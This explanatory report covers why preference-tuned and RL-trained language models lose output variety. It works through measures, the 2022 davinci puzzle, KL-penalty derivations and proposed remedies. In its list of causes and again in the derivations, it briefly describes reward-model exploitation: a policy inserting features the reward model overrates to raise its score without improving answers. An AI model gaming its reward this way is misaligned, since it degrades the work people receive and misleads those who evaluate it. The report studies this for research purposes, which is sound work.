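# Why preference-tuned and RL-trained language models narrow their outputs, and whether the causes predict goal-directed behaviour

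## What mode collapse is and the four proposed causes

Mode collapse is a large loss of variety in a language model's answers to the same prompt, compared with its base model, the version trained only to predict text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times and each time joked that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged. In another of the paper's examples, a model asked to name a US state chose California 95% of the time. An earlier paper, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), reported that 909 of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT were identical to one of 25 jokes already in circulation.

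The term "mode collapse" comes from earlier work on image generators, some of which produced only a few kinds of picture. In statistics, a "mode" is the most common value. Less variety is sometimes better. If a model's best estimate is that a claim has an 80% chance of being true, most users would rather read "probably" every time than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. Losing variety is harmful in creative writing, in simulations of human populations, and when someone samples many answers in the hope that one is right. Gwern Branwen's overview page *Generative AI mode collapse* points out why the loss is easy to miss: each single answer usually looks better after tuning, and the loss appears only across a large body of outputs.

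### How a base model becomes a chatbot

A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It produces an answer by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to tokens and to whole answers. Post-training changes the probabilities a policy assigns.

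Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic recipe, which OpenAI applied to its GPT-3 model. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers that people have written. Next, labellers rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to human choices:

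P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the scores are equal, there is an even chance that a labeller prefers A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

A score gap therefore estimates how lopsided human opinion is, and its size can be wrong even when its direction is right. Opinion is often not very lopsided. The labellers Ouyang and colleagues hired agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The score also depends on only one prompt and one answer at a time, so the fiftieth telling of the coffee joke gets the same score as the first.

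In the last step, reinforcement learning (RL), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. The full procedure is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its objective has two parts:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the reference model, normally the SFT model from which RL starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues applied this penalty at every token to stop the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model.

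Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward model's score. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

Newer pipelines often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer, for example by matching a number or running tests on code. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies one such pipeline in Olmo 3, a family of open models. The "Think" version went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The RLVR stage had no KL penalty, so the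 penalty cannot explain any collapse at that stage.

### What "collapse" can mean

People use "collapse" for at least three different things. A model may have low policy entropy, meaning it gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. It may give few distinct answers to one prompt, which is what this report calls mode collapse. Or it may drift to the same content whatever the prompt.

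An invented example shows how these come apart. Suppose someone asks a model four times for a day trip from Paris, and gets:

- "Take the train to Rouen and see the cathedral."
- "Why not Rouen? The cathedral alone is worth the fare."
- "Rouen is easy by rail; begin at the cathedral."
- "For a day out, try Rouen and its cathedral."

The wording differs from the first word on, so the entropy is well above zero, yet the traveller has received one suggestion. Another model might always write "Take the train to ___ and see the cathedral" and fill the gap with Rouen, Reims, Chartres or Amiens, each with equal probability. Its entropy is very low because only one token varies, but the traveller has four places to choose from.

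Sameness across prompts can vary independently of both. A model that tells only one joke about coffee may tell a different one about tea. Conversely, a model can arrive at the same subject in many different ways, like the over-optimised OpenAI model that, by Paul Christiano's account, turned every story into a wedding party.

Karouzos and colleagues found a real counterpart to the day-trip case when they prompted Olmo 3 models to write short stories. Between the base model and the Think model, an index of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while an index of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

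### How researchers measure it

Policy entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities. At each position it is −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens, and researchers average it over positions. A position where the next token is certain contributes zero, and one with four equally likely tokens contributes 2 bits. The fill-in-the-gap model above, with ten tokens to the sentence, averages 0.2 bits per token. Tracking policy entropy during training takes little compute, but the measure does not distinguish a choice of destination from a choice of synonym.

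Embedding distance is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An encoder network turns each answer into a vector, and the distance is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. It is 0 when the encoder does not distinguish between the answers and near 1 when they have little in common. The 0.54 and 0.20 for the Olmo 3 stories are embedding distances computed on 16 answers per prompt.

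The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosine similarities between K answers, after dividing the table by K. It equals 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they are all unrelated. Sixteen answers in two unrelated groups of eight identical texts score 2. If fifteen are identical and one is unrelated, the score is only about 1.26, because a rare alternative adds little. For the Olmo 3 stories, the score fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the Think model.

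Both measures are only as reliable as the encoder they use. Karouzos and colleagues also ran a classifier that judges whether two texts agree or contradict each other. On balance, the Think model's stories still contradicted one another, so their plots had become more similar but not identical.

Another measure, for tasks with checkable answers, is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose two models are each right on half of all attempts. If one always solves the same half of the questions and never the rest, its pass@16 is 50%. If the other has a 50% chance on every question, its pass@16 is above 99.9%. This difference comes entirely from how much each model's answers vary. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites several studies in which pass@k for k above 1 falls during post-training, whether by SFT or by RL. But pass@k barely distinguishes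 between models when questions are easy. On a set of school mathematics problems, the Olmo 3 models all reached a pass@16 of 94 to 97%, although the base model got 56% of single attempts right and the Think model 93%.

Embedding distance and the Vendi score also fall when a model stops making mistakes, because wrong answers tend to differ from right ones. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost anything of value.

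### The 2022 puzzle

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, then at Conjecture, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. The base model gave many different replies to the question "Are bugs real?", but the tuned model nearly always replied that there is no one answer to this question, often assigning more than 99% probability to each token.

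Random numbers gave a cleaner test, since labellers are unlikely to have asked for a favourite. When asked for a number between 0 and 100, davinci chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The tuned model strongly preferred 97, and it stayed biased when the prompt said the number came from a fair die. However, a prompt written as a Python session produced a fairly even spread. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar effect when they asked for a set of US states with probabilities. The stated probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in a pre-training corpus. At least some of the variety therefore survives tuning, and whether it appears depends on the form of the prompt.

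Janus also tried to restore variety by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities. At 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the text became incoherent, but the stock phrases still appeared until the first nonsense word. This suggested that tuning had done more than scale the base model's probabilities up or down.

Janus's most lasting observation was of what janus called attractors, endings the model tended to return to even after its text was changed. Janus rewrote part of an answer about bugs and let the model continue. The continuation fit the new words but usually returned to the original ending, that it is up to the individual to decide, in one case word for word. One altered version did not return to it. Janus found nothing comparable in davinci, even at low temperatures. These observations rest on a modest number of hand-picked prompts. Janus also suspected that the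 tuned model was based on code-davinci-002 rather than davinci, although the two models' random numbers looked much alike.

The post and its title originally blamed RLHF. Then janus learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction at the top. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on highly scored samples from models. Only the successor, davinci-003, was trained with RL against a reward model.

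The correction removed the post's main evidence that RLHF causes mode collapse, but did not rule it out completely. According to Jan Leike, one of the leaders of OpenAI's alignment team, the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had already collapsed, SFT could have copied their collapse. The episode does establish that a model can show the full pattern without undergoing RL itself. Later comparisons of entropy across the davinci models examined which training step was responsible.

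### Four proposed causes

Researchers have since proposed four main causes. The first is typicality bias. Annotators prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, so the reward model learns to score familiarity, and tuning then concentrates the policy on what the base model already found most likely. Zhang and colleagues argue that this could happen even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser. The second is an overconfident reward model. People may prefer one answer to another by 55 to 45, but if the learned score gap implies 90 to 10, RL makes the policy favour that answer much more strongly than people do. The third is reward-model exploitation, in which the policy finds a feature that the reward model overrates and puts it into every answer, raising the score without improving the answers. The fourth occurs in RLVR and doesn't require a reward model. Each update makes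 the successful answers that the policy happened to sample more likely, so the policy samples them more often still. Policy entropy falls, and other correct answers disappear before they are rewarded.

Several of these causes could operate in the same model, because they involve different faults: the annotators' taste, the size of the learned gaps, the errors in the scores, and self-reinforcing RL updates. None of them is plain imitation of a narrow set of examples, which is the most direct explanation for text-davinci-002's narrow outputs.

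The choice between causes matters partly because some readers took mode collapse as a sign that a text predictor had turned into an agent. Janus wrote that the tuned model's behaviour "resembles that of a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", and added that the significance of this was still unclear. The attractors suggest this reading because a text that absorbs an interruption and then returns to its ending looks a little like outcome-directed behaviour, which changes its means when circumstances change so that it still reaches the same result. It also looks like a strong habit about how such answers end. If annotators' liking for familiar phrases produced the ending, there is no reason to suppose that the model's behaviour was outcome-directed. A policy that had learned to raise its score by whatever route each prompt left open would be a more serious candidate for outcome-directed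 behaviour.

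## Derivations: what the KL-penalised objective predicts

Typicality bias, overconfident reward models and reward-model exploitation all act through the same objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For any given reward and reference model, exactly one policy maximises this objective, and its formula takes a few lines of algebra to derive. We can use that formula to work out how varied a model's answers would be if training worked perfectly. If the optimal policy is narrow, a better optimiser will not restore the variety and may remove more of it.

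### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is then the average, over answers y drawn from the policy π, of

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The term in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Call its sum over all answers Z and divide by it:

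π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective is largest when π equals π*. DPO has the same optimum because Rafailov and colleagues derived it from this formula.

So the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, much as a Bayesian update multiplies a prior by the evidence. Nobody can compute Z for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible text, but it cancels when one compares two answers A and B:

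log[π*(A) / π*(B)] = log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, build their analysis on this ratio. They also show that each step of the usual training gradient reduces the divergence between the policy and π*. On their account, this kind of RL trains the policy to match π*, so the useful question is what π* looks like.

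### Small gaps and ties

Suppose the reference model gives outputs A and B the same probability. The odds of A over B at the optimum are then exp((r(A) − r(B))/β), which grow exponentially with the difference in reward. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, A is more than 10^43 times as likely as B. With β = 0.1, the same gap makes A only 2.7 times as likely. The optimum therefore becomes narrower as β gets smaller relative to the reward gaps.

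If A and B have the same reward, the last term disappears and their probabilities keep the ratio they had in the reference model. This case matters for RLVR, where correct answers usually earn 1 and wrong answers 0. If the reference model uses one correct method fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity, because they call a distribution multimodal only when every high-reward answer has a high probability. Compared with the reference model, though, only the wrong answers have lost probability. Exact ties in reward therefore explain why RL does not spread a policy over rare correct answers, but something must break those ties for the policy to become narrower than its reference model among equally good answers.

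When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer the optimal policy favours. In one simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the likelier answer had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. The optimal policy gives the two answers equal probability when β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched to preferring the rarer answer as they lowered β from 0.15 to 0.10.

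In simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, both the standard "reverse" KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the "forward" penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), could produce one peak or two, depending on β. This is evidence against the common suggestion that the direction of the divergence is at fault. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking, and forward KL is thought to cover every mode, but GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting a restricted shape, such as a single bell curve, to a target with two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks. They also derive the optimum for the forward penalty, β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula differs from the optimum for the reverse penalty, but it also preserves the reference ratio between answers with equal reward.

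### Changing the reward to keep every good answer

If the formula determines which answers survive, one can work backwards and choose rewards that keep all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method for this Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch of sampled answers, it sets a threshold for what counts as good. Among the good answers it picks as an anchor z the one the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

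r(z) + β · log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

while the others keep their original rewards. The added term exactly offsets an answer's disadvantage in the reference model. If the anchor is fifteen times as likely as another good answer and β is 0.1, the bonus is 0.27. At the optimum all good answers are equally likely, including ones whose original rewards differed, so the threshold has to mark a level above which differences do not matter.

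In the clearest test, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, and earned a reward of 1 for any valid answer. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split and still learned the required format.

Results on open-ended chat were weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model against a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. Before training, the ten answers contained 4.01 distinct kinds of response on average. After training with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, the averages were 3.96 and 3.88. MARA raised the average to 4.14 with the reverse penalty and 4.62 with the forward one, but the standard errors were around 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out, and not by much. MARA also scored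 higher than both standard algorithms on a reward model not used in training. Diversity measured by embedding distance, however, fell from 0.220 before training to between 0.186 and 0.193 after it, with or without MARA.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA on a model that proposes drug molecules. Within a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, it found 6,834 distinct molecules above a quality threshold, compared with 6,569 for the existing method. At a stricter threshold, it found 1,796 compared with 1,614, and these counts varied widely between runs. MARA did not consistently improve measures of the molecules' structural diversity.

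### What typicality bias adds

Annotators who favour familiar text would break ties in a predictable direction. Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the answer and α measures how strongly annotators favour text that a language model finds likely. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r_true(y)/β) · exp((α/β) · log π_ref(y))

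The last factor is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so it merges with the first:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers of equal quality, the optimal policy assigns probability in proportion to π_ref(y)^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which strengthens the reference model's existing preferences among these answers, as lowering the sampling temperature over whole answers would.

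Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the reference model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. The odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5^6, or about 11.4 to 1, and the first joke's share rises to about 92%. With α = 0, the share stays at 60%. With α = 0.5 and a much stronger penalty, β = 1, it rises only to about 65%.

These figures assume that annotators respond to the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues fitted their estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, to log-likelihood per token. If annotators respond to the average per token, the exponent for answers of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). For two jokes of 50 tokens each, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1, and the first joke's probability rises from 60% to 61%. The direction of the effect is the same, but we cannot tell from the derivation alone whether it is large.

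The formula also uses one model as both the measure of typicality and the starting point of RL. If typicality follows the base model but RL starts from an SFT model, the optimum multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the base model's probabilities raised to the power α/β. The policy then moves towards outputs that are likely under the base model, which may differ from those that are likely under the SFT model.

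### How the objective magnifies preferences

Typicality bias is one reason why people might prefer one answer to another. The objective magnifies a preference whatever its source, even when the reward model has measured it correctly. A reward model is calibrated if its score gaps match people's actual choices. If a fraction p of people prefer A to B, the correct Bradley–Terry gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the odds at the optimum are

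π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and notes that β usually lies between 0.01 and 0.1. Training therefore raises preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer A, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 produces A 99.9999% of the time.

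The two jokes show the same effect. With odds of 1.5 to 1 in the reference model and α = 0.5, typicality bias creates a score gap of 0.20. Annotators with that bias would choose the more familiar joke about 55% of the time, a preference that would be easy to miss in a small sample of comparisons.

Suppose people prefer A by 55 to 45 and the reference model gives both options equal probability. The calibrated reward gap is 0.20, and at β = 0.1 the optimal odds are about 7.4 to 1. If an overconfident reward model has instead learned a gap of 1, which would be right for a preference of 73 to 27, the optimal odds are about 22,000 to 1. The table gives the optimal odds for several gaps, with equal probabilities in the reference model.

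| Score gap | Preference it implies | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 50 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 51 to 49 | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 0.20 | 55 to 45 | 1.2 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | about 500 million to 1 |
| 1 | 73 to 27 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | more than 10^43 to 1 |
| 1.39 | 80 to 20 | 4 to 1 | 1 million to 1 | more than 10^60 to 1 |

At β = 0.1, the objective alone turns a 55 to 45 preference into an 88% share for A, and overconfidence multiplies the odds by a further 3,000. At β = 1, the same overconfidence would do little harm, raising A's share from 55% to 73%. At β = 0.01, it would hardly matter because the calibrated reward model has already removed B almost entirely. Overconfidence reduces variety most at intermediate values of β, where a calibrated reward would still leave the minority answer a visible share.

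Slocum and colleagues suggest that the optimal policy would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people have no strong preference, but this depends on β. A preference of 51 to 49 gives the favoured word a share of 98% at β = 0.01 but only 60% at β = 0.1, and if people are indifferent, there is no preference to magnify. With more than two answers, the result also requires that a single score per answer can reproduce everyone's choices. No set of scores can do that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

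Typicality bias and errors in the reward model fit into one expression. The log-odds of A against B at the optimum are

(1 + α/β) · log[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] + (true gap + error gap) / β

where the true gap is the difference in quality and the error gap is whatever the reward model adds by mistake. An overconfident reward model has an error gap that points the same way as people's preferences, so it exaggerates an ordering that was already right. Reward-model exploitation needs an error gap that favours some feature people don't value, and the error can then reverse the ordering. The algebra treats the two alike. If a stock phrase earns one undeserved point, the optimum at β = 0.1 favours answers that contain it by the same 22,000 to 1.

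### Where the pressure comes from

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the other half of the objective, the average reward, and treats the penalty as only opposing collapse. The second description fits the algebra better, because the penalty keeps some probability on other answers. Without it, the optimal policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if only 51% of people prefer that answer, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

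Slocum and colleagues are nevertheless right to object that one coefficient, β, sets both how closely the policy must follow the reference model and how strongly the objective rewards variety. The KL divergence is a cross-entropy, which is high when the policy generates text to which the reference model assigns low probability, minus the policy's own entropy. A developer who wants more variety has to raise β, which also keeps the policy closer to the reference model's bad answers.

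Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the two parts separate coefficients. Call the weight on entropy η and keep β for the cross-entropy. The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η)

Setting η = β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. At η = 1, preferences enter at their true strength, so a 55 to 45 preference contributes odds of 55 to 45. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model this way and compared it with a DPO model sampled at higher temperatures. At a given level of quality, their model's answers were more varied for all nine pairs of quality and diversity measures they plotted. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, it solved 10% more than standard DPO, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

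The best results came from values of η between β and 1, and quality fell when η was too high. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noise in the data is the reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets. If much of that disagreement is error, amplifying the majority view filters some of it out, as a majority vote would. Some sharpening is then desirable, because an objective that reproduced every preference in proportion would also reproduce the raters' mistakes. The experiment supports the derivation in one respect, since changing the entropy coefficient changed the variety of the trained model's answers in the predicted direction.

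### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for a problem that remains even when the reward model is perfect and β is 1, so that the objective doesn't magnify preferences. The optimal policy still weights those preferences by the reference model's probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A only 1% and B 99%. The optimal policy then gives A about 2.3%. If the reference model never produces A, the optimal policy never does either, however many people prefer it.

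This differs from the collapse that Slocum and colleagues describe, because the lopsidedness comes from the reference model. In the example, RL makes the answers slightly more varied, raising A's share from 1% to 2.3%, but the policy still does not match what people want. Xiao and colleagues treat small β separately in an appendix, where they find that at β = 0.1 a preference above 70% becomes a share above 99%, the same magnification that Slocum and colleagues derive.

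To see whether lopsided reference models occur in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But these are probabilities of exact strings, so they provide little evidence of how lopsided a model is between opinions. Each extra token multiplies a string's probability by a number below 1, which usually makes a longer answer far less likely than a shorter one, and Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a possible explanation for their result. An opinion that people can express in thousands of ways may also be common even if each wording is rare.

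Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy alone, which makes the optimal policy match the reward model's preferences exactly. The pure form sometimes produced broken text, including one answer that repeated a single word, because nothing kept the policy's output close to natural language. A modified version applies the entropy bonus only where the reference model finds the text likely enough. With β = 1, this reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured as a KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Side effects included longer answers. In the runs at β = 0.1, the version with the smallest mismatch wrote answers of 256 tokens on average, against 131 for standard RLHF.

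### From the optimum to a trained model

A derivation can show that a cause would be sufficient for collapse under stated assumptions, but not that the cause operates in a given model. The figures above also depend on the doubtful assumptions that training reaches the optimum and that a given β always represents the same strength of penalty.

In the published version of their paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude that the objective induces collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". This applies to the distribution that maximises the objective, but developers often stop training well before the model reaches it. Xiao and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy that OpenAI appears to have used. In the chat experiment, the models trained with GRPO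 and RLOO gave nearly four distinct kinds of response in every ten samples, far from the single response that a very small β would imply.

Training can also produce a policy narrower than the optimal one. In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, both answers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy should have kept the model's initial ratio of 1s to 2s. Nearly every ordinary run dropped one of the numbers. Under the formula, a strong initial preference for 1 could explain runs that ended on 1 but not a run that ended on 2, so the updates themselves or chance in the sampling must have contributed.

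The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the reward as well as on β. Only the ratio r/β enters the optimum, so multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10. DPO fixes the scale, because its formula ties β to the Bradley–Terry probabilities. With a separate reward model, a developer may rescale the scores before RL, so a β of 0.1 in one pipeline can be a weaker penalty than 0.01 in another. Xiao and colleagues observe that β could correct a badly scaled reward model. If the differences between its rewards are five times too large, β = 5 shrinks them to the right size. The usual values of β, well below 1, would correct only a reward model whose differences are too small.

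If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimal policy, because it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents it as a corollary that the KL penalty rules out collapse altogether. The premise and the algebra are correct, but they exclude only a probability of exactly zero. In the example of the 80 to 20 preference at β = 0.1, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so someone who sampled a thousand answers would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing it at all.

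## Measurements: do annotators and reward models favour typical text?

According to the derivation, typicality bias sharpens a policy whenever α, the weight annotators put on familiar text, is above zero. Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) made the most direct attempt to measure α in real preference data.

They expected a positive α because of older work in cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more after seeing them often (the mere-exposure effect), and they judge things that come easily to mind to be more likely (the availability heuristic). Work on processing fluency suggests that people take easily read text to be truer and better. According to schema congruity theory, people accept information with less scrutiny when it fits what they already believe. All four ideas suggest that annotators would favour typical text, but they come from research on other tasks. An annotator comparing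 two chatbot answers under written guidelines might well reward an unusual answer when the prompt calls for one.

### The HelpSteer regression

The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. For each answer they calculated ℓ, the average log-probability per token under a base model, as a measure of how typical the text is. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model:

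P(A rated more helpful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)))

If helpfulness ratings had nothing to do with typicality, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation. When one answer was a standard deviation more typical than its rival, its odds of getting the higher rating rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model, which means it would win about 59% of the time.

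Zhang and colleagues also ran the regression on all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness ratings, and controlled for the difference in correctness. The estimates were slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

### What else the coefficient could measure

One of two equally correct answers may still be clearer, more complete or better organised. A base model may assign that answer a higher probability for the same reasons, since garbled sentences and non sequiturs are improbable. Some of α may therefore reflect annotators' sound judgment of quality.

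Typicality and quality are hard to separate. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) describes an attempt to build pairs of short stories that differed in predictability but not in quality, using Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories much less predictable, but one of them contradicted itself about whether a river existed. Some of the less predictable stories chosen from an ordinary batch also had breaks in their logic. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and judged the more predictable story better in six. Eight pairs are very few, and the researchers had picked four of them as extreme cases. Still, readers with no fondness for clichés could produce a positive α simply by preferring the better story.

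Length may also contribute to α, because the regression has no term for it. The first few tokens of a text are hard to predict, and they count for more in a short text's average. When Nik Khah and Bahreini first scored their stories without the writing prompt, a story consisting of the single word "Silence" scored as extremely surprising. Scoring each answer after its prompt, as Zhang and colleagues' formula does, reduces this problem but may not remove it. If annotators prefer longer and fuller answers, part of that preference could appear in α.

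Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler test on other preference datasets in an appendix. They counted how often a base model gave the higher probability to the answer that had won the comparison, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four datasets. The rates ran from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance is 50%. They were lowest for OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, in which people compared summaries, at 51.6% to 56.4%. The bottom of that range is within sampling error of chance. The rates for UltraFeedback were higher, at 57.5% to 60.2%, but its labels come from GPT-4, so they are not direct evidence about human taste.

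Zhang and colleagues did not match these pairs on quality. A base model that assigns higher probability to better text would score above 50% even if annotators had no preference for typical text. The HelpSteer regression is therefore the only one of these tests that even partly isolates typicality.

Its coefficient is also per token, so one has to divide it by the answer's length before using it in the exponent γ. With β = 0.1 and answers of 200 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 gives an exponent of 1.03, rather than the 6.7 it would give without the division.

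That small exponent can still matter because it acts on large differences. Two answers that are one standard deviation apart in the HelpSteer pairs differ by about 0.6 nats (natural-log units) per token, or more than 120 nats over 200 tokens. The more typical answer gains about 0.35 in score, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies its odds by about 33. If annotators do reward typicality itself, the measured bias is large enough to make a well-optimised policy favour typical answers, but it does not imply the near-total collapse that an exponent of 6.7 would suggest.

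Even a perfect measurement of α would not show that typicality bias caused the collapse of any particular model. Showing that would require training one policy on ordinary preferences and another on preferences with the typicality component removed, then comparing the variety of their answers. Zhang and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they list the correction of biased reward models as future work. In their measurements on Tülu 3, an open model family built on Llama 3.1, variety had already fallen after SFT, which involves no comparisons between answers. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave a model too narrow or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

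### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues also derived a prompting method, Verbalized Sampling, from their account of typicality bias. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. That response is the best-known joke when the prompt requests one joke, but it contains several jokes when the prompt requests a distribution.

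They back this with a short proof, which assumes total collapse, meaning the model always returns the same text for a given prompt. If that text is a plain list, picking from it at random makes every item equally likely. If the text also gives a probability for each item, picking according to those probabilities can match the base model's distribution as closely as the stated probabilities do.

In the experiments, models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. The table gives the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage.

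| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with one answer per request. Human raters also found the answers more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), their average rating rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems. Quality scores from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by about one point out of 100 for poems and jokes and by nearly three for stories.

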